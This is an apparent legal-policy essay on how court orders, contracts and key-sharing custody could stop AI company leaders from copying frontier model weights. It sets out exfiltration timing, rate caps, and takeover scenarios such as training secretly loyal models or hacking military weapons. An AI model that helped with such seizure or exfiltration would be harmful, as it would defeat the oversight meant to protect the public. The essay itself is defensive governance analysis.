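In many contracts, both sides agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Such a clause did not help Ben & Jerry's in a federal court in New York. According to an article quoted in Adams Drafting's *My Version of an "Irreparable Harm" Provision*, Delaware courts treat these clauses as binding admissions, whereas federal courts give them little weight.

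Delaware's position is a little less generous. Laster (2026), in *Meteora Capital Partners, LP v. Roadzen Inc*, said a contract clause stipulating irreparable harm is typically sufficient to show it, but a judge can disregard the clause where such harm plainly doesn't exist. In an earlier case, the investor Renco relied on its contract to show irreparable harm when it sought to inspect the Humvee maker's books. Noble (2016), in *AM General Holdings LLC v. The Renco Group, Inc*, said such a clause lightens the applicant's burden and settles a close case. He still refused the inspection, because it would have given Renco almost everything it could win at trial.

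Custodians who asked to inspect the company's machines could lose for the same reason. They would do better with a continuous feed of access records from the day the agreement starts. If the company cut the feed, they could ask a judge to preserve an existing arrangement. The clause on irreparable harm should also include the reasons for it, chiefly that nobody can reliably recall a copied model and that most of the harm would fall on people outside the contract. A judge who doubts the clause would then have some facts to consider.

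### Specific performance

Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract. A court grants it only if the contract is valid and clear, money would be an inadequate substitute, and the order would not do more harm than it prevents. In the *Meteora* case, a company had promised to help an investor remove restrictions on selling its shares, but did nothing for nearly two years. Laster ordered the company to comply. He reasoned that the hardships generally weigh against the party in breach, since it only has to do what it agreed to do.

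In the example, a judge could fairly easily order the company to recognise the university as a custodian again. An order to put every future model into custody would be harder, because engineers would have to cooperate for years and the parties could argue about each new model. White & Case's *Inside Del. Determinations of Specific Performance in M&A* (2024) finds that judges are reluctant to order performance that involves many steps and several possible outcomes. It also describes a 2023 case in which the court declined to order a Philippines-based company to complete a merger, partly because the order would be difficult to enforce there.

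A contract clause providing for specific performance does not guarantee that a court will order it. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Mercury Partners Mgmt., LLC v. Valo Health, Inc.* (2024), the trial judge refused to apply such a clause because the order would have been unworkable, then dismissed the case because the Court of Chancery had no authority over what remained. Drafters should therefore break the company's duties into small steps that an outsider can check, such as encrypting a named file within five days of the end of training.

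If the company ignores an order, the Delaware Court of Chancery can appoint someone else to carry it out at the company's expense, even before trial. An outside engineer could then encrypt the file if someone supplied the passwords.

### Disputes over who holds office

Section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute lets the court decide who validly holds office as a director or officer. A weight custodian is neither, so the university could not use this procedure to contest its dismissal. The procedure would help if the founders had removed a director whom the custodians or a trust had elected.

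While such a case is pending, judges customarily bar the directors in control from acting outside the ordinary course of business, according to a 1994 ruling quoted in a filing on Docket Alarm. AI engineers copy model files every day, so the company could describe a suspicious transfer as ordinary. The custodians should ask for an order that expressly covers decrypting or moving the weights.

*Delaware Supreme Court Emphasizes the Limited Scope of Section 225 Cases* (2024) describes a ruling that a judge in a section 225 case may examine a share issuance to decide whose votes count, but may not rescind a transaction. If directors who did not validly hold office had already transferred the weights, the rightful directors would need a second lawsuit to reverse the transfer.

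The freeze also ends when the judge decides the case. In a fight over a television company, Vice Chancellor Will (2025), in *Ramon Diez Barroso v. Vasallo TV Group LLC*, held that the final ruling had dissolved the interim order, and refused to issue a new one for the length of the appeal. Custodians should therefore ask for a permanent injunction in the final judgment, because an appeal does not automatically suspend that kind of injunction.

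A judge can also remove a director who has committed a felony or breached fiduciary duties, as H2O's *DGCL Sec. 225* notes. But removal requires an earlier conviction or judgment, and founders who control the votes could then elect another ally.

### Receivers and court custodians

A judge can take control of property, or of a whole company, away from its managers. Section 226 of the statute calls the person who takes over a "custodian", a role unrelated to the custodians of a model's weights. The court can appoint one when the stockholders are too divided to elect directors, when a split board threatens the business with irreparable injury, or when the company has abandoned its business. In 2015 the court used a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two owners could not work together. A board united in wanting to end weight custody meets none of these three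 conditions.

Practical Law also lists a receiver who serves while a lawsuit is pending. Appointing one doesn't require a deadlock, but judges treat it as a last resort and usually look for fraud or serious danger to property. The custodians would have a better chance if they asked for a receiver over only the encrypted file and the disputed key share, leaving the managers to run everything else. No Delaware court appears to have appointed a receiver for model weights.

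A custodian who fears giving in to threats could more simply place its key share under a court's control. The rules of the Delaware Court of Chancery let a party to some lawsuits deposit a "deliverable thing" with a Delaware bank or trust company, if the judge agrees. The hardware token that holds a key share should qualify. Once it was deposited, nobody could withdraw it without the judge's permission, so threatening the custodian would not get it released.

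### Whom an order binds

An injunction works because people obey it, not because it physically prevents copying. A chief executive who wants to copy several terabytes of model weights usually needs other people's help. Under the rules of the Delaware Court of Chancery, an order binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, but only if they actually know about it.

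| Recipient | What the order could require | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Leave the key shares and weights alone | Disobedience, or a flight abroad |
| Engineers | Refuse to decrypt or copy, and keep the access records | Nobody tells them about the order |
| Replacement custodian | Deposit the share with a bank | The share has already gone |
| Cloud provider | Block transfers from named storage | It can't recognise a renamed or re-encrypted file |
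| Bank | Hold payments for machines outside the approved list | The payments look routine |
| Affiliate or buyer | Refuse delivery | It is outside the court's reach |

The company's leaders control its internal email, so they could keep the court's order from the engineers for a while. The custody agreement should give the custodians a current list of everyone who can access the weights, with direct contact details. Many engineers would probably refuse to help the leaders once they knew they could personally be held in contempt of court.

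An order is less certain to bind outside suppliers. A cloud provider that knew of the order and then helped move the file would probably count as acting in concert, but one that only kept renting out the same machines might not. The custodians could name the provider as a defendant, as Smart Home did with a bank, or have it sign the custody agreement at the start.

The order must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and can refer to another document only if the court files the two together. The custodians should attach the digital fingerprint of the weights and a list of the places that store them. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the order should cover altered versions too.

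### Copies that already exist

A judge can order the company to surrender or delete a copy of the weights, but it is hard to check that the company has complied. When the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021, it relied on a sworn statement that the company had done so. A court could go further and send in a forensic expert, who could search the machines that somebody disclosed but not a drive that had been kept hidden.

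A federal trade secret law allows a stronger measure. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send marshals to seize property without warning to stop a secret from spreading. Only the secret's owner can apply, but the law counts someone with a licence as an owner. A custody agreement could therefore license the custodians to use the weights for inspection and recovery. A judge might consider such a narrow licence artificial, and the seizure would work only if the custodians knew where the copy was.

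Even if nobody finds every copy, an order against using or selling them has some value, because reputable cloud providers and customers would stay away from the model. That would hurt someone who wanted to sell it, but not someone with enough private computing power to run it in secret.

### Contempt

People who disobey a court order can face fines or jail for contempt. A defendant may try to avoid this by blaming an outsider, as a software supplier did in *P.C. Connection*. The supplier, a group of companies under one man's control, had agreed to keep its customer's software running until the judge ruled. On Christmas Eve 2020 it cut the customer off and blamed a company in India that it said it neither owned nor controlled. Laster found this explanation too vague and imposed a penalty of $50,000 a day until the service came back.

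An AI company could similarly claim that an affiliate had made the copy. Fifty thousand dollars a day is about $18 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford, so the judge would have to set a much higher figure. In election disputes, the penalty for a corporation that disobeys the court is at most $5,000, according to FindLaw's *§ 227. Powers of Court in elections of directors*, but the court can also punish its officers and directors, so orders should name individuals.

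Daily penalties work when the person can end them by obeying. The supplier could end them by switching the software back on, but an executive can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists. Someone who cannot comply has a defence, and a judge who suspects a hidden copy may not be sure enough to keep the executive in jail. Criminal contempt can punish the original disobedience but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

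### What executives risk personally

When a company breaks a contract, its executives do not usually owe the damages, because the company made the promise. The simplest solution is for the chief executive and the founders to sign the custody agreement too, each promising not to seek a key share or use an unauthorised copy. A judge could then enforce those promises against them personally.

Otherwise the main claim is for breach of fiduciary duty. Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though Delaware does not let them excuse disloyalty or bad faith. In the litigation over Kinder Morgan's purchase of the pipeline company El Paso, the judge considered such a clause when he assessed irreparable harm, because stockholders would struggle to collect damages from the independent directors (Brauerman 2012, *Injunction Junction, Not Our Function*). Knowingly violating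 the charter generally counts as bad faith, so leaders who ignore a custody article risk more of their own money than leaders who break a contract. They may be safer if they move the weights through a deal with another company they own. Delaware revised section 144 of its corporate statute to protect many such deals when the right people approve them, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog finds that this eliminates most claims for damages.

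Criminal law covers only some of what the leaders might do. Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in federal prison, but prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed. A chief executive who copied the weights to a private server could well be guilty, but one who had the company decrypt its own model, citing research as the reason, probably would not be unless a trust or another party owned the secret.

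The federal computer crime law punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database in return for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the law covers opening files that are off limits to a person, not misusing files the person may open. By that reasoning, a chief executive with permission to open the weights commits no computer crime by opening them for a bad purpose.

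Custody could change the answer by locking the weights with a key that no executive can assemble alone. The court left open whether a written rule is enough to make a file off limits or a technical barrier is needed, and a custody arrangement would have both. The leaders might still argue that they speak for the company and can authorise themselves to use its machines. They could not make that argument about the university's server, so stealing a key share from it would be a much clearer crime.

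### If the company goes bankrupt

A company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy usually keeps its managers while it reorganises its debts. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, including a suit over custody of the weights. The managers can also ask the bankruptcy judge to let the company reject contracts that both sides are still performing, and judges generally defer to the managers' business reasons.

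In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy has the effect of a breach and does not take back rights the contract has already given. The company could therefore stop encrypting new models and leave the custodians with a claim for damages, probably worth very little. But the custodians would have a good argument for keeping the key shares they already held.

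Custodians might also be able to keep their shares of the key without breaking the automatic halt. Chicago had impounded the cars of drivers who then went bankrupt, and in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021) the Supreme Court held that merely keeping the cars did not violate the main rule against taking control of a bankrupt's property. A custodian who keeps a share is in a similar position. But another part of the law requires people to hand over the bankrupt company's property, and the managers would argue that this includes the key to its own model. A trust that owns its share outright has a better answer to that argument than a university that holds one under a contract.

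The judge may also approve a sale of the weights free of other people's claims. The custodians would have to object before the sale. Even if it went ahead, the buyer would receive an encrypted file. The agreement should not rely on a clause that transfers the weights or keys when the company becomes bankrupt, because bankruptcy law makes many such clauses unenforceable.

Leaders cannot file for bankruptcy just to escape custody. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware dismissed the bankruptcy of a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson had created to handle lawsuits over its talc, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A company that is in financial distress could still use bankruptcy against a custody contract. Using it against a custody statute would be harder, because bankruptcy's automatic halt on legal action does not stop a government from enforcing its safety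 laws.

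## How fast courts act compared with a seizure of control

A court order protects the weights only if people obey it before the leaders get what they want. Courts can act quickly: in two of the disputes below, judges froze matters within hours of a request in one case and within two days in the other. But a computer can copy a frontier model in less than an hour, and one dismissed chief executive kept control of his company for about two years.

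### Four stages against one file transfer

The legal response has four stages. Somebody discovers the breach, lawyers file a case, a judge issues a first order, and the people who run the machines comply. If these stages take D, F, O and C hours, and the leaders need S hours to complete the seizure, the legal response is fast enough only if D + F + O + C < S.

Suppose the leaders want to put a readable copy of the weights on a private server. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a ten-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so each terabyte takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A three-terabyte model takes 40 minutes. The leaders could shorten the transfer by first storing each number less precisely, which makes the file smaller but loses some of the model's quality.

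The estimates below for the custodians' side are rough, but they allow a comparison.

| Stage | Well-prepared custodians | Unprepared custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A few minutes, from an automatic alert | Weeks or months, if ever |
| Filing | 3 hours, with most papers already drafted | Several days |
| First order | 3 hours, if a judge acts without hearing the company | 2 or 3 days |
| Compliance | 1 hour, with a list of engineers to call | A day or more |

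Even the well-prepared custodians need about seven hours, long enough for the leaders to copy the model ten times. A faster judge would not change the result, because the other stages would take four hours even if the judge signed the order the moment it was filed. The same is true of an agency that can act without a judge, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

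Slowing the copying is more promising. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. A cap of 90 megabits a second would stretch the transfer of three terabytes to about three days, which gives prepared custodians a fair chance of getting a court order. But the company's own employees normally set such a cap, and it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The custodians would have to control both the cap and physical access to the site.

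### When the leaders need months

A readable copy does not by itself give anyone power over a country. To run a frontier model at scale, the leaders also need a great many chips, electricity and money. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers, two of which, openly loyal AI staff and secret loyalties, also depend on governments and armies using AI systems. They expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, though competition could rush them. A chief executive who took this route would have to train a disloyal model, get it through testing, sell it and wait until the buyer relied on it. That would probably take many months, long enough for a court to act.

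Suppose the leaders copy the weights on day 0 and an inspector finds the copy on day 45. The custodians file on day 48 and get an order on day 51, and the cloud provider shuts off the leaders' machines on day 55. If the leaders needed 180 days of use to secure their position, the shutdown stopped them with 125 days to spare. They may still have copies of the weights, but they have lost the computers they needed to run them.

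Detection takes up 45 of those 55 days. Weekly inspections would cut the total to at most 17 days, saving at least 38, whereas faster courts could save no more than the other 10. Detection can also take much longer than 45 days. When xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in public filings, few people noticed for over a year.

But the leaders may not need 180 days. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If that cut the leaders' plan to 30 days, the same shutdown on day 55 would come 25 days too late. Faster thinking helps most with plans that consist mainly of thinking, such as finding a legal loophole or a flaw in military software, and less with plans that have to wait for a factory or an army's purchasing office. The worst case for a court is therefore a plan to hack weapons that an army already uses, because the leaders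 wouldn't have to wait for the army to adopt AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the hackers might not need to take over many weapons.

### Five disputes over control

Each of these disputes shows how long it took to get an order and how long it took to get actual control, though none concerned model weights.

| Dispute | Time to an order | Time to actual control |
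|---|---|---|
| CBS v. National Amusements (2018) | Two days to a temporary freeze, which the judge lifted a day later | The controlling stockholder never lost it |
| OpenAI's board (November 2023) | No court order | The dismissed chief executive was back in four days |
| Twitter v. Musk (2022) | Seven days to a trial date, and no final judgment | 107 days from lawsuit to completed sale |
| Nexperia (2025 and 2026) | Hours | Weeks in Europe, and still none in China after more than a year |
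| Arm China (2020 to 2022) | No court order, but a failed dismissal in 2020 | About two years |

Shari Redstone controlled about 80 percent of the votes in the broadcaster CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10 percent of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. On Sunday 13 May 2018, a committee of independent directors decided against the merger. The directors feared that she would replace them, so they proposed issuing new voting shares to all stockholders, which would have cut her share of the votes to 17 percent. The board was to vote on the proposal on Thursday evening, and on Monday the committee asked a Delaware judge to stop her from interfering before then.

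In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery took about two hours after the filing to set a hearing for Wednesday at 2 p.m. An hour before the hearing, National Amusements announced that it had rewritten CBS's bylaws by written consent. Now 90 percent of the directors had to approve issuing the new shares at two meetings held at least 20 business days apart, so Redstone's three nominees on the 14-member board could block it. Chancellor Andre Bouchard froze everything at the end of the hearing, but on Thursday he refused the directors' request and lifted the freeze.

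The board met that evening, as Courthouse News had reported it would, and approved the shares on condition that a court found them lawful, but it never issued them. The two sides had settled by the time *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) discussed the ruling that October. CBS merged with Viacom the following year.

Redstone had two days' warning of the hearing and used the time to protect her control. AI leaders with the same warning and a ten-gigabit link could copy about 200 terabytes. Bouchard's reasons are more encouraging for custodians. He thought Delaware precedent favoured letting a controller act first to protect her control, partly because the court could later undo an unfair bylaw or dismissal, as it had for Hollinger's directors. A court can't undo the copying of a file, so custodians could argue that it should not let the leaders act first.

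**OpenAI.** The board's dismissal of Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 took effect at once, but by the following Tuesday he was set to return, after more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Nobody asked a court to intervene, and a contested hearing on the CBS timetable would have taken half of the four days. Custodians with key shares would have one advantage over those directors, because employees can't decrypt the weights by walking out, but they would have to withstand the same lobbying over the weekend.

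**Twitter.** Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, then announced on 8 July that he was pulling out. Twitter sued in Delaware on 12 July and asked for a trial in September, while Musk wanted to wait until February 2023. On 19 July, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that the trial would take place in October. Early that month, Musk offered to go through with the purchase. McCormick paused the case and gave him until 28 October, and he completed the purchase on the 27th. A firm trial date was enough, without an order to buy the company, probably because Musk expected to lose. But American courts could reach his shares and businesses, and waiting until October would not prevent the sale.

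**Nexperia** is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company whose controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to put changes to Nexperia's production assets under state supervision. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, accuses Zhang of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that he controlled outside the group. An AI company's chief executive who moved model weights to an outside company they controlled would be doing much the same.

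The next day Nexperia's chief legal officer, finance chief and operations chief went to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam (Peng, 2025, *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech's Control of Dutch Unit*). The court acted within hours and without hearing Zhang. *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025), a Dutch lawyer's account, says the court had never before granted immediate relief that way. It suspended Zhang and gave a Dutch lawyer control of Wingtech's shares (Sterling, 2025, Reuters). On 7 October the court confirmed Zhang's suspension. By 19 November the minister saw no sign that the alleged transfers were continuing and suspended his own order.

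The court had much less success in China. Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025) reported that the Chinese unit published its own instructions to employees on 18 October. The unit also refused to make payments, so headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It acknowledged in its summary, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, that the rift with the Chinese divisions developed after its first measures. In August, Nexperia (2026) said that it had no control over the Chinese entities, which had been outside its governance since October 2025.

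The court tried again on 11 November 2026, with measures that Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) describes as a shield against interference by Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech as saying that most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total. A company that defied one of these obligations would therefore reach the limit after 20 days and face no further fines under it for continuing. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, where it is suing Nexperia and a court has frozen some of Nexperia's assets.

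An AI developer with a data centre abroad could face the same split. Local managers tend to obey whoever pays them and whichever court can punish them, so a custody agreement should require that the weights stay in places where courts will enforce it.

Arm, the British chip designer, ran its Chinese business, Arm China, as a joint venture with the investment firm Hopu. The venture first tried to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, in 2020 over conflicts of interest, according to Ye (2022). Wu refused to leave and kept the company's seal, which in China serves as a company's signature on contracts and official papers. The Wire China describes a two-year stand-off in which the venture could not make major business changes. Arm also had trouble auditing the venture's accounts, which it had to do before listing its own shares.

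The stand-off broke when the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative on 28 April 2022, with what Che, in the *South China Morning Post*, calls the apparent help of the Chinese government. Arm (2022) declared the problem resolved the next day. But Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reported a letter, apparently signed by 430 employees, saying that Wu was still in charge, and a week later he was still refusing to hand over his duties. By then the authorities had issued a new seal, so the old one he had kept was no longer much use to him.

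### Who has to go to court

Wu gained from every month of argument because he already had what the other side wanted. Wingtech has gained in the same way in China. Yicai's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese operation began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and has since restarted work at a plant in Dongguan that once handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments. In both disputes, the side with the stronger formal claim had to ask someone else to remove those in possession.

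Custody can put the leaders in the weaker position. Suppose the chief executive in the running example demands a readable copy of the weights and all three custodians refuse. The company has two key shares and needs a third, so it has to ask a judge to order a custodian to hand one over. That would normally take a trial, and Twitter's would have started 97 days after it sued, even though the judge had agreed to its request for a faster schedule. The custodians could therefore expect to keep the weights locked for about three months, or longer if there were an appeal, simply by continuing to refuse.

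Suppose one custodian gives in at six o'clock on Friday evening. The company can assemble the key within minutes and have its copy before seven. The other two custodians get an alert, file at nine and persuade a judge to sign an order by midnight. That would be unusually fast, but still five hours late. The custodians then have to look for copies and prove who made them, and every delay helps the leaders. The only difference from the earlier case is that one more key share has moved, since the contract, the charter and the judge are the same.

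So the custodians have to hold out for as long as the case lasts, which is hard in the running example because the company needs only one more share. Suppose each of the three custodians has a 5 percent chance of giving in during any month, independently of the others. Over three months, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. If the company held only one share and needed two custodians, the chance would be about 5.5 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, and pressure on one custodian would probably reach the others too. Still, a company that needs only one more share can use the delay to pressure the custodian most likely to give in, so the custodians should insist that the company hold only one share before they rely on slow courts.

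Delay stops helping the custodians if the company trains a successor model outside custody in the meantime, much as Nexperia's Chinese unit found wafers elsewhere. The custodians should ask the judge at the start to place any new model in custody until the case ends.

### Notice periods and delayed changes

A notice period gives the custodians more time to go to court. If the leaders must announce a change N hours before it takes effect, the courts can act in time as long as D + F + O + C < N + S. With 21 days' notice, as in California's agreement with OpenAI, the 40 minutes needed to copy the weights hardly matter. The CBS directors got a ruling three days after filing, so even badly prepared custodians should get a hearing within three weeks.

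Custodians might not get a trial before the notice period ends. A period long enough for one would have to last at least 90 days, even if the case moved as fast as Twitter's, and few companies would accept that for every change of custodian. A better rule would be 30 days' notice, extended automatically until the dispute is resolved if a custodian goes to court or arbitration within that time.

A custody article could also follow Redstone's bylaw, which required the CBS board to vote twice, at least 20 business days apart, before issuing the new shares. The company's board would have to hold the same two votes before proposing to end custody. Directors who had agreed under pressure would have about a month to reconsider, and employees, investors and officials would have time to object. The leaders could also use that month to campaign, and Altman's return shows that they may be better at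 it than the directors.

Leaders can break a 30-day notice clause if the company can give a new custodian a working share on the day it appoints one. As with a disputed dismissal, the outgoing custodian should therefore keep its share until the notice period has ended and the other custodians have confirmed that there is no dispute. Until then, a replacement friendly to the leaders would have no share to hand over.

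The main drawback of delay is that a bad custodian stays in place longer. Suppose hackers steal the university's share. They can't open the weights with one share, so a month's delay may be tolerable if they have no ties to the company's leaders. The delay is much more dangerous if they might sell the share to the leaders, who need only one more. The agreement should let the other custodians suspend the university at once, but suspension does not cancel the stolen share.

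Cancelling a stolen key share is harder than replacing Arm China's seal, because no official can declare a cryptographic key worthless. Issuing new shares of the same key would not be enough, since the company could have kept its two old shares and could combine them with the stolen one. The custodians would need to supervise while the weights are re-encrypted under a new key and every file that the old key opens is destroyed. That requires decrypting the model inside secure hardware, and a dishonest operator would have the most to gain from being present at that step. A custody agreement should have a rehearsed procedure for this, with observers from at least two custodians.

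### No access during a dispute

The agreement must also set out what happens to the weights during a dispute, because otherwise whichever side holds them decides. A safer default is a freeze that starts when a custodian gives notice of a dispute and lasts until a judge or arbitrator rules. During the freeze, nobody may make a readable copy of the weights, move them out of approved hardware or transfer a key share. Leaders who started a dispute to get at the weights would then block their own access.

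By default, approved hardware should keep serving customers. Otherwise a single custodian could demand a higher fee by threatening to shut down the business. Nexperia shows how a dispute that interrupts supply can harm customers who have no part in it. The Dutch court wanted to preserve the status quo, but China's export restrictions and the company's internal split led to chip shortages that stopped production at some customers' factories.

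The agreement should keep the weights locked until somebody independent releases them. If the freeze expired after, say, 60 days, as some companies would want, it would lose most of its value because the leaders could drag the case out until then. The agreement should also make a custodian who starts a dispute in bad faith pay for the delay. An arbitrator could dismiss a frivolous dispute within a few days.

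Emergencies are the strongest objection to all of these delays. Engineers may need to repair a dangerous fault in the model, or a flood may threaten the building that stores it. But most emergencies don't require a readable copy. Staff can shut a model down without opening the file and move an encrypted copy to another approved site. The agreement can allow shutdowns at any time, and moves with one custodian's consent and immediate notice to the others.

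A few emergencies do require access to the weights, such as an urgent retraining to remove a behaviour that is hurting people. Whoever drafts the agreement has to weigh the cost of waiting against the risk that the request is a pretext. Suppose a ten-day delay costs the company and its customers $20 million a day, and one request in a hundred is really an attempt to take a copy. Each delay then costs $200 million, so waiting is worth it only if a stolen copy would do more than $20 billion of damage. A stolen copy of a minor model might do less damage than that, but a copy of a model that could help someone take over a state could easily do more, although nobody can calculate such a loss with any confidence.

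The company will tend to favour quick access, because it bears the losses from delay while the public bears most of the risk from a stolen copy. The custodians have the opposite bias, since they lose little by refusing. An arbitrator who is always on call could decide urgent requests within 24 hours and allow engineers to retrain the model inside the secure hardware, provided that custodians watch and no copy leaves the hardware. Some harm could still occur during those 24 hours. The company should have to accept that risk before it signs, and tell customers who depend on the model that an urgent repair may take a day longer.
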